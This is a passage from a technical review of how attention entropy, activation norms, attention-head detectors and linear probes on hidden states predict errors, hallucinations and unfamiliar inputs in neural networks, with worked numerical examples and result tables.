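The score did much less well against human judgement. Native Latvian speakers compared the outputs of two systems on 200 sentences in each direction. The entropy penalty for the output words alone agreed with the raters on 56% of pairs from English to Latvian and only 40% from Latvian to English. Rikters and Fishel report these results as 0.123 and -0.200, which are the agreements minus the disagreements, divided by the total number of pairs. They suspect that the penalty lowers the scores of good translations that do not follow the source word by word.

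The score still worked as a filter. Rikters and Fishel had their systems translate millions of news sentences to create extra training data, kept the better-scoring half and trained new systems on it. They report that filtering raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by up to 2.22 points. The attention filter produced better systems than a language-model filter for Latvian to English and for both directions between English and German, but worse ones for English to Latvian.

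The filter did well from Latvian to English, even though the raters had disagreed with the score there. The results can differ because the raters compared two translations of the same sentence, while the filter compared translations of different sentences and could succeed by removing gross failures such as the one about traffic accidents. The filter also used all three penalties, so its success doesn't show how much entropy contributed. Fomicheva and colleagues later tested entropy separately in their 2020 comparison.

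Kumar and Sarawagi studied calibration. They gave each system the correct previous words, so that early mistakes could not compound, and split its predictions into two groups at an attention entropy of 1.0.

| System | Calibration error, low entropy | Calibration error, high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| English to German, 4 layers | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| English to German, 8 layers | 4.8% | 5.4% |
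| German to English, standard | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| German to English, GNMT | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| German to English, GNMT, probabilities of 0.8 to 1 only | 3.9% | 5.9% |

Calibration was worse at high attention entropy in four of the five systems. In the fifth, the German-to-English system built on Google's deeper GNMT architecture, the pattern held only among predictions with probabilities between 0.8 and 1. Kumar and Sarawagi report this restricted figure only for that system, so it is weak support for the pattern. Several of the calibration differences are also below one percentage point.

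They then used attention entropy to recalibrate the probabilities. Their method resembles temperature scaling, except that the temperature changes from token to token. It depends on the attention entropy, the token's original probability, how much of the source the system has covered, and whether the token is the end-of-sentence marker. Recalibration raised BLEU by up to 0.4 points without retraining the translation system. The end-of-sentence marker was very badly calibrated in the original systems, so some of the gain probably came from correcting it rather than from attention entropy.

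### Attention entropy against predictive entropy

Measuring attention entropy would be unnecessary if it only rose and fell with predictive entropy. Xu and colleagues compared the two in PEGASUS and BART, transformers that read a news article with one half of the network and write a summary with the other. They added up the attention to the article over all heads and layers, removed the most-attended tokens as described, and grouped the writing steps by predictive entropy. Mean attention entropy was lowest where predictive entropy was between 0 and 0.5. It rose with predictive entropy up to about 1.5 and then levelled off, except for BART on one of the two news datasets, where it kept rising.

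Copying may explain why attention is more focused when predictive entropy is low. On the more extractive dataset, median predictive entropy was 0.95 when the model wrote a pair of words that occurs in the article and 2.27 when the pair was new. At low predictive entropy, attention concentrated on a few tokens, including the word the model had just written and the word it was about to write. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model finds its last word in the article and copies the word that follows. They do not claim that focused attention causes low predictive entropy.

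Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a weak negative correlation between attention entropy and predictive entropy as Qwen3-8B-Base solved mathematics problems. Over 97,995 tokens of its responses, the correlation was -0.19, so a linear fit would account for less than 4% of the variance.

The tokens on which the two measures disagree help explain why. Peaks in predictive entropy did not generally coincide with peaks in attention entropy. Words such as "Maybe", "Wait" and "First" tended to have high predictive entropy and low attention entropy, since many continuations were possible but the model drew on few positions. Words such as "divide" and "minus" showed the reverse, since they were easy to predict but the model drew on many positions. In one response, the model wrote "x-2=e", and the mistaken "e" had unusually high predictive entropy.

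The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things in at least four ways.

- Xu and colleagues measured cross-attention, which runs from the summary to an article that often contains the next word. Li and colleagues measured self-attention, which covers the problem, the model's own earlier reasoning and any sink at the first token.
- Xu and colleagues plotted the means of groups, while Li and colleagues correlated single tokens.
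- Xu and colleagues combined all layers. Li and colleagues used one.
- A summary often repeats its source, whereas a mathematical argument has to combine earlier results.

Averaging tokens in groups can make a weak relation look strong. Suppose attention entropy rises by 0.2 for every unit of predictive entropy, and that predictive entropy and the scatter around this trend both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across single tokens is then only 0.20. In groups of 1,000 tokens, the scatter of the means shrinks to about 0.03, and the means form an almost perfect line. But averaging within narrow groups can't reverse the sign of a relation, so the negative sign in the mathematics data must come from the kind of attention, the layers or the task. Neither study varies these one at a time.

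A low correlation with predictive entropy means attention entropy may carry additional information, but that information may not be about errors. Li and colleagues used attention entropy to choose which tokens a model should learn from during reinforcement learning, and didn't test whether it detects errors. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable, while training on the 20% with the highest collapsed in five of eight runs. They interpret attention entropy as a measure of how widely a token draws on its context, and explicitly not as a measure of difficulty.

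### Detectors that follow selected heads

More recent detectors use attention without taking its entropy. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, began with an observation about Llama 3.1 8B. Asked what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VIII, the model answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 usually gave a high weight to the previous token, but that weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Their method, RAUQ, turns such drops into a score for the whole answer:

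1. In each layer of the middle third of the network, it selects the head with the highest average weight on the previous token.
2. It gives the first token of the answer a confidence $c_1$ equal to its output probability $p_1$.
3. For each later token, it mixes the token's probability with the confidence carried over from the token before, where $a_t$ is the selected head's weight on that earlier token: $c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$.
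4. It averages $-\log c_t$ over the answer in each layer and takes the largest of these averages as the uncertainty.

Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for base models. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the selected head gives the previous token a weight of 0.6 each time, the confidences are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.46, and the uncertainty is 0.47. If the weight drops to 0.1 only at the second token, that token's confidence falls to 0.23, which in turn lowers the third to 0.29. The uncertainty doubles to 0.93, although the output probabilities are the same.

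RAUQ uses a head's attention weight on the previous token, which is different from attention entropy. If a head's weights change from 0.9 on the previous token and 0.1 on another token to 0.1 and 0.9, its entropy stays at 0.33 nats, but the weight RAUQ uses falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

Across four base models and three kinds of task, RAUQ had an average AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, which depends only on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. RAUQ's lead was larger in some cases, such as question answering with Llama 3.1 8B (0.724 against 0.701). Perplexity scored higher on summaries by Qwen 2.5 7B (0.661 against 0.629).

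Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them in the best possible order. The averages below are for Llama 3.1 8B across twelve datasets. Attention Score is an earlier method that uses only the logarithms of attention weights.

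| Method | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens and selected heads only | 0.144 |
| RAUQ without attention weights | 0.330 |
| RAUQ without carrying confidence forward | 0.388 |
| RAUQ, complete | 0.413 |

Selecting heads helped Attention Score, but attention alone remained a poor detector. It was useful when combined with the output probabilities. For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the token's probability with a confidence based on predictive entropy and raised $\alpha$ to 0.9, leaving the attention term a weight of only 0.1. On two such models, the complete method averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for predictive entropy alone.

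### Does the choice of head matter?

According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, averaging over all heads in a layer largely hides the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested this on six instruction-tuned models in *The Map of Misbelief*. When they replaced the selected head's weight with the average over all heads, AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.007 on five models and fell by 0.006 on the sixth. These small differences do not support the claim that the method depends on finding the right head. Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on some of the benchmarks they then reported, so their comparisons with untuned baselines probably make the attention methods look better than they are.

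Hajji and colleagues also tried using the average attention weight on all earlier tokens instead of the weight on the previous token. On passages that contradict themselves, this variant separated Qwen 2.5 7B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The original method reached 0.71, and predictive entropy reached 0.51, barely better than guessing. They attribute these results to the model's attention to the passage.

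A problem with this explanation is that answer length could account for some of the 0.72. Attention weights sum to one, so their average over a long text is close to one divided by its length, however the head distributes them. The attention term in step 3 then nearly vanishes, and each token's confidence is about $\alpha$ times its probability. The exception is the first token, which keeps its full probability in the original recipe. If the variant follows that recipe, longer answers look more uncertain. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and equal token probabilities, a five-token answer scores 1.29 higher than a one-token answer.

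### Detectors that learn which heads to use

Researchers with labelled answers can fit a weight for every head. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats each head's attention as a network of links between tokens and computes the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how a network is connected. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are the entries on its diagonal. Each eigenvalue is the average attention that a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus the weight it gives itself. For example, a token that receives 0.2 on average and gives itself 0.3 has an eigenvalue of -0.1.

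The method takes the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is right or wrong, using labels from another language model. Attention Score sums the log-determinants of the attention maps over the heads. Each log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of each token's attention weight on itself. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions.

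| Features | TriviaQA | CoQA | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinants summed over heads, no fitting | 0.532 | 0.493 | 0.538 |
| Log-determinant of each head, fitted | 0.842 | 0.769 | 0.748 |
| Eigenvalues of the attention maps, fitted | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Eigenvalues of the Laplacians, fitted | 0.889 | 0.830 | 0.791 |

With the same statistic (the first two rows), keeping the heads separate and fitting their weights raised AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.31. Switching to the Laplacian added another 0.05, so most of the improvement came from learning how to weight the heads. Regressions that used all layers also did better than those that used the best single layer, so the useful heads are not all in one layer. These comparisons are with other attention features, and do not show how much information the method would add to output confidence.

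Attention Head Entropy, the method in Liang and colleagues' survey that fits a regression to one entropy per head, also learns its weights from labelled answers. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) instead picks a few features and sets thresholds on 50 to 100 examples to look for faulty calls to outside tools, such as a financial database. With Llama 3.1 8B on finance tasks, a combination of three features, each from a different layer, caught 86.1% of the faulty calls, and 81.0% of its alarms were correct. One of the three is an entropy from the first layer, though it may be the entropy of the attention graph's spectrum rather than of the attention weights.

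The strongest results from these detectors thus come from combining attention with output probabilities or from fitting weights to many heads, rather than from entropy itself. A fair test of entropy would keep the heads, labels and regression fixed and change only the statistic. Binkowski and colleagues compare three statistics this way, but entropy isn't one of them.

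## The case for activation norms

The case for activation norms is simplest in a classifier that computes its logits from the last hidden vector $f$ without first normalising it. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the logit of class $i$ as

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f = \|f\|\,\|w_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight vector of the class and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $w_i$ and $f$. Lengthening $f$ without turning it multiplies every logit by the same factor. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67 and a predictive entropy of 0.83. If $f$ doubles in length, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, the top probability rises to 0.87 and the entropy falls to 0.44. The predicted class stays the same.

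Once a network classifies a training image correctly, making the image's activation vector longer lowers the loss further, so training favours long vectors. An unfamiliar image may match few of the patterns that the network learned to respond to, and its vector would then be shorter.

The norm of the last vector may add information to the output probabilities of such a classifier, even though it already affects them, because the same logit can come from vectors of different lengths. With a class weight vector of length 1, a logit of 2 could come from a vector of length 2.5 that points roughly along the class direction (a cosine of 0.8) or from one of length 10 that points mostly in other directions (a cosine of 0.2).

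### Choosing the layer

The norm also depends on where in the network one measures it. Yu and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of blocks. Each block outputs $M$ grids of numbers, called channels, and each channel responds to one kind of visual pattern. Their FeatureNorm sets negative entries to zero, takes the L2 norm of each channel and averages over the channels:

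$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{\sum_{w,h}\max\big(z_m(w,h),\,0\big)^2}$$

In a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, unfamiliar images often had norms as large as familiar ones in the last block, but clearly smaller norms in the block before it. One way to choose a block without access to unfamiliar images is to cut each training image into nine squares, shuffle them, and pick the block in which the original images have the largest norms relative to the shuffled ones. This method selected the second-to-last block in three of six networks, an earlier one in a fourth, and the last block in the other two, both trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

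The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better.

| Network | Familiar images | Output confidence | Best other method | FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 50.6 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 28.7 | 13.5 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 46.5 | 39.3 |
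| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 67.0 | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 68.8 | 53.5 | 27.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 68.1 | 49.4 | 35.6 |

Yu and colleagues also recomputed the CIFAR-10 networks' output probabilities, replacing the last block's norm with the selected block's. This lowered the false acceptance rate of output confidence from 50.6% to 35.6% for ResNet18 and from 64.8% to 56.6% for VGG11. The last block's norm therefore contributed to these networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar images.

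FeatureNorm's error rate depends on how detailed the unfamiliar images are, which the averages don't show. Photographs of house numbers are plainer than the familiar CIFAR-10 images and have small norms, and with the WideResNet, FeatureNorm wrongly accepted only 3.8% of them. It wrongly accepted 48.7% of photographs of places, which are about as detailed as the CIFAR-10 images. With ResNet18, it wrongly accepted 62.5% of the photographs of places, slightly more than output confidence did (60.7%). Highly detailed images can have larger norms than familiar ones in the early blocks, which respond to edges. A poor-quality photograph of a familiar object, however, has a small norm.

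These experiments test whether activation norms can identify unfamiliar images. But a network can also mislabel an ordinary photograph, and FeatureNorm's success on house numbers doesn't show that it would detect such errors.

### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer an explanation for why unfamiliar images have small norms. They use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and consider layers whose activation function maps negative values to zero or near zero. For any one input, the logits equal some matrix $C$ times a hidden layer's activations $a$. Replacing each entry of $C$ with its sign, +1 or -1, gives a cruder classifier that uses the same activations.

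Suppose the activations are (3, 0, 4, 0) and the signs for the correct class are (+, -, +, -). The crude logit of the class is 3 + 4 = 7, which is also the L1 norm. A class with signs (+, +, -, -) gets 3 - 4 = -1. When the signs for the winning class match the pattern of active and silent neurons exactly, the norm equals the largest logit of the crude classifier. Otherwise the norm $\|a\|_1$ exceeds the logit $\psi_k$ of any class $k$ by a limited amount:

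$$0 \le \|a\|_1 - \psi_k \le \|a\|_\infty\,\|\text{sign}(a) - b_k\|_1$$

Here $b_k$ holds the signs for class $k$ and $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest activation. Park and colleagues argue that training aligns the signs, and the gap did shrink during the training of a five-layer network on CIFAR-10.

If the norm is a kind of classifier confidence, it should share some of the weaknesses of output confidence. Park and colleagues use this to explain why their norm-based detector does worse than distance-based detectors on images of textures, which are very unlike the training photographs.

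Another of their experiments suggests that the norm reflects exposure during training more than reliability. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random yes-or-no labels, which carry no information about the images. The norm still separated the training images from unfamiliar ones, but it did not separate new images of the familiar kinds from unfamiliar ones. When images with the same label were related in meaning, it separated both. When every image had the same label, so the network had nothing to tell apart, the norm didn't separate even the training images from unfamiliar ones.

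Training also affects when neurons stay inactive, but the ordinary norm does not count inactive neurons. Park and colleagues therefore divide the L1 norm by the number of active neurons. The vector (3, 0, 4, 0) scores 7/2 = 3.5, while (2, 1, 2, 2), which has the same L1 norm, scores 7/4 = 1.75. On CIFAR-10, this change raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 92.4% to 94.9%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC from 58.0%, only slightly better than guessing, to 92.3%, compared with 86.9% for output confidence. Most of the detector's success on ImageNet therefore came from the count of active neurons.

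### When short vectors look familiar

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) report that the pattern of smaller norms on unfamiliar images does not hold across models in general. They note that the evidence of Park and colleagues came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of the features in each direction. It classifies distant images as unfamiliar and assumes that all classes have the same spread. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the norms (lengths) of the feature vectors varied much more than this assumption allows, both between classes and within them. Long vectors received large distances and short vectors small ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Many unfamiliar images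 had short vectors, so the detector accepted them as familiar. It can accept plain black images for the same reason.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the distance. On NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images, this lowered the false acceptance rate for SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved.

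The length may still carry information. Discarding it helps the Mahalanobis detector because that detector mistakenly treats a short vector as a sign that the input is familiar, while FeatureNorm takes it as a sign of the opposite. But the variation in length between classes is a problem for FeatureNorm too. If pictures of one kind of animal usually have short vectors, a single threshold on the norm will reject ordinary pictures of that animal.

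How well the norm signals uncertainty also depends on how the network was trained. Haas (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, normalised the feature vectors of ResNet classifiers during training but not at test time. The norm was then a good proxy for uncertainty, because familiar images produced longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. It worked much less well in networks trained without normalisation. The norm can therefore be informative even when it had no direct effect on the output during training.

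### Why transformers differ

Language models also normalise the final vector, but they keep doing so after training. The usual step is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization and RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean, both cancel the vector's overall length. The classifier argument that a longer vector gives a sharper output therefore fails here.

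A change in only part of the vector still matters. The unembedding, the matrix that turns the normalised vector into logits, responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Suppose the final vector has length 10, lies entirely in directions that affect the logits, and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0. Adding a component of length 17.3 in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero increases the total length to 20, by Pythagoras. The normalisation then divides by twice as much, so the logits shrink to 2, 1 and 0, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. The longer vector has made the model less confident, the reverse of what happens in the classifier.

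### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that language models have neurons that work this way. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron computes a number called its activation, multiplies its output weights (a fixed vector) by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

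Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with unusually large output weight norms but little direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. They selected six, known as entropy neurons. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were presumably useful in some other way.

To see where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues next sorted the 768 perpendicular directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to each. The response drops nearly to zero at around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the few directions beyond this point, which form what they call an effective null space. For each neuron, they measured the share of its weight vector's length that lies in the last 12 directions, which would be about an eighth for a random vector.

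To test whether entropy neurons affect the loss through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated this with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the entropy neurons' effect on the loss much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

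Lower confidence hedges against large losses. In the example above, shrinking the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the most probable token comes next, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the least probable one does. Stolfo and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-2's neuron 2378. Its activity slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented much larger losses on confident mistakes. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

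The same neuron is active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each passage once. GPT-2's loss and entropy fell sharply on the second copy because it could copy from the first. When they held neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy, entropy on the second fell by up to a further 70%. Two other entropy neurons had a slight opposite effect, so not all entropy neurons lower the model's confidence during repetition.

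Induction heads drive part of neuron 2378's activity. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Disabling three of them returned the neuron's activation almost to its level on the first copy of the repeated text. Because of this link, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigated whether entropy neurons regulate how models copy from their context.

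Some neurons change a model's confidence without using the norm, so measuring the norm would miss their main effect. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text.

Entropy neurons give the activation norm a causal role in a language model's confidence, but they are limited evidence for using the norm as an extra signal of uncertainty. They act by changing the output probabilities, so predictive entropy already includes their effect. To improve on predictive entropy, the norm would have to reflect uncertainty that the output probabilities don't capture.

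### Removing LayerNorm, and comparing base and tuned models

If entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm, they should stop working without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's variable divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing the activation of any of the three main entropy neurons at its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

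The modified GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original. Its average predictive entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Its loss was 2.76, close to the 2.74 of a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The neurons also had less effect in the control than in the original, so fine-tuning alone had weakened them. Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large to come only from the loss of these neurons.

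Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-training makes models overconfident either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in the last layer of base models and their post-trained versions. The two sets largely overlapped, and the overlapping neurons had very similar output weights relative to the unembedding. But this comparison covers weights, and a neuron with the same output weights can still be more or less active after post-training.

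### Other reasons for a long vector

Several things unrelated to uncertainty affect the norm, including the token's position. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the norm at the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, nearly ten times the norm at other tokens. The first token therefore raises the average norm more in a short text than in a long one. If its norm is 3,600 and every other token's is 400, the average is 560 for a text of 20 tokens and 416 for one of 200. A study that used this average to predict errors could find a relation that was due to the length of the text.

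The norm also tends to grow with depth, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the outputs were all equally long and perpendicular to one another, the norm after 16 layers would be twice the norm after four. A raw norm from layer 20 is therefore not comparable with one from layer 5.

A few very large entries can also dominate the L2 norm, because it squares each entry. For example, a vector with one entry of 100 and 767 entries of 1 has a norm of 103.8. Raising all the small entries to 1.5 increases the norm by only 4%, whereas without the large entry the increase would be 50%. Hidden vectors in transformers often have such large entries, so the norm may mostly reflect one or two of them.

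Token frequency can also produce a misleading correlation between activation norm and loss. Common words are often easy to predict, and if their vectors differ in length from those of rare words, the norm will correlate with the loss even if it is useless for comparing two predictions of the same word. Researchers can control for this by comparing tokens of similar frequency, at similar positions and in the same layer.

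### Changes in length across layers

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, avoid some of these problems by looking at how a vector develops from layer to layer. They record the vector $m_\ell$ that the MLP in each layer $\ell$ adds at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. From these vectors they compute eleven features per layer. Two that depend on length are the relative update magnitude $r_\ell$ and the cumulative coherence $c_\ell$:

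$$r_\ell = \frac{\|m_\ell\|}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\|m_k\|}, \qquad c_\ell = \frac{\big\|\sum_{k\le\ell} m_k\big\|}{\sum_{k\le\ell}\|m_k\|}$$

In a model with four layers whose updates have lengths 1, 1, 2 and 4, the average length is 2 and the relative magnitudes are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The final coherence is 1 if all the updates point the same way, and 0 if the last one points opposite to the other three and cancels them. Most of the other features measure angles between updates, or between an update and the final sum. Two of the eleven features are numerically identical, and another equals 1 minus a different feature, so a linear readout receives nine distinct features.

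Eusebi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is wrong, using the features from every layer and each feature multiplied by output confidence. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. They measured the error rate among the answers left after abstention, averaged over all possible abstention rates, so lower is better. The table gives some results as percentages. HaluSum concerns summaries and CosmosQA tests reading comprehension.

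| Model and questions | Output confidence | Features alone | Features with confidence | Nonlinear probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 26.5 | 25.6 | 22.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | 11.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CosmosQA | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

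The full method beat output confidence in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, and the features alone did so in 35. The gains were largest where output confidence ranked answers badly, and were often tiny where it already worked well.

The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because its regression learned from thousands of labelled answers while output confidence used none. Eusebi and colleagues did not fit a similar regression to the probabilities of all four options. Doing so might have achieved some of the same improvement, for example by correcting a model's preference for answering "A".

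The result is also only indirect evidence for norms. Doubling every update leaves all eleven features unchanged, so the regression cannot use the vector's overall length. Eusebi and colleagues also did not test the length features without the angles. Carmichael's study of GPT-2 did include the norm of the whole activation vector, but as a control for his probe.

Some evidence suggests that the length features matter. Eusebi and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama 3.2 3B, one right and one wrong, that had nearly equal output confidence and that the regression had classified correctly. On HaluSum and a set of dialogue questions, relative update magnitude contributed most to distinguishing the two answers, mainly in the second half of the network.

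The direction of the relation depends on the task. For Qwen2.5 14B on HaluSum, unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network predicted errors, which Eusebi and colleagues interpret as a late correction after the model had settled on an answer too early. On CosmosQA, the strongest sign of error was a sideways drift in the middle of the network, and the signal was not concentrated in the last layers. Eusebi and colleagues had to fit a separate regression for each model and task. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of the fitting, the method beat output confidence in only some cases.

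## The case for linear readouts trained on hidden states

Eusebi and colleagues needed a separate regression for each model and task, as supporters of trained readouts would expect. They think a hidden vector contains evidence about likely errors, but that finding the relevant direction requires labelled examples. Suppose a network is usually right when its hidden vector is near (4, 3) and usually wrong when it is near (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so the norm can't be used to distinguish them. A readout with weights of 1 and -1 gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of -1.

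Liang and colleagues also argue that the final hidden state contains at least as much information about the coming loss as the token probabilities do, because the model computes the probabilities from that state, and this step can lose information but can't add any. This doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work, since a weighted sum may be unable to extract the information.

### The probe recipe

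Training a probe takes five steps:

1. Run the network on inputs with known answers and save its hidden vector $h_i$ for each input $i$, at one layer and one token position. The last token of the question allows a forecast before the model answers. A token after the answer allows a judgement of that answer.
2. Label each vector with a number $y_i$, either the loss or a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
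3. Standardise each entry of the vectors to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training examples, and fit the weights.
4. Repeat for other layers, and choose the layer that does best on a second set of examples.
5. Measure the chosen probe on a third set.

For a numerical label such as the loss, the usual method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

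$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

For right-or-wrong labels, logistic regression converts the score $s = w^\top h + b$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and minimises the log loss, usually with the same penalty on the weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 768 weights could fit 500 labelled answers perfectly even if the labels were random, and it would then fail on new answers.

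Choosing the layer requires separate data because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 40 layers of a network had a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured score had an independent random error of about 0.02, the highest score would average about 0.74. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the bias is smaller in practice. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) avoids the choice by fixing one middle layer in advance, because earlier studies found middle layers best.

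The examples also need to be controlled for question difficulty and prompt length. *LUMOS* (2026), which chooses the layer on a development set as in step 4, pairs every question with one right and one wrong answer. Because each question appears once with each label, a probe can't do well just by recognising hard questions. Prompt length also predicts failure on its own, so *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* subtracts the part of each hidden-vector entry that a linear fit on prompt length predicts, though this doesn't remove any nonlinear relation with length.

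### Attention entropy, norm and predictive entropy as extra columns

A regression on hidden states can include other signals as extra columns:

$$s = b + w^\top h + v_1 \cdot \text{attention entropy} + v_2 \cdot \text{norm} + v_3 \cdot \text{predictive entropy}$$

Adding norms and entropies as extra inputs to a linear probe can help because the probe can't compute them exactly from the hidden states. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) combines hidden activations with the predictive entropy at each token of the question and answer. For multiple-choice questions, *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* adds the probabilities of the four options and their entropy. It sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest so that the first is always the output confidence, whichever letter the model chooses.

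The fitted coefficients are hard to interpret when the columns are correlated. Suppose we standardise everything and use only predictive entropy and attention entropy to predict the loss. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their correlations with the loss, and $r$ their correlation with each other. Ordinary least squares then gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{c_1 - r\,c_2}{1-r^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{c_2 - r\,c_1}{1-r^2}$$

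The table shows the coefficients when predictive entropy has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss and 0.8 with attention entropy.

| Correlation of attention entropy with loss | Coefficient of predictive entropy | Coefficient of attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | -0.28 |

In the second row, attention entropy is a fair predictor by itself but adds nothing once predictive entropy is included. In the third row, attention entropy rises with the loss, but its coefficient is negative, so among tokens with the same predictive entropy, those with more widely spread attention have a lower loss. This doesn't mean that spreading attention would reduce the loss.

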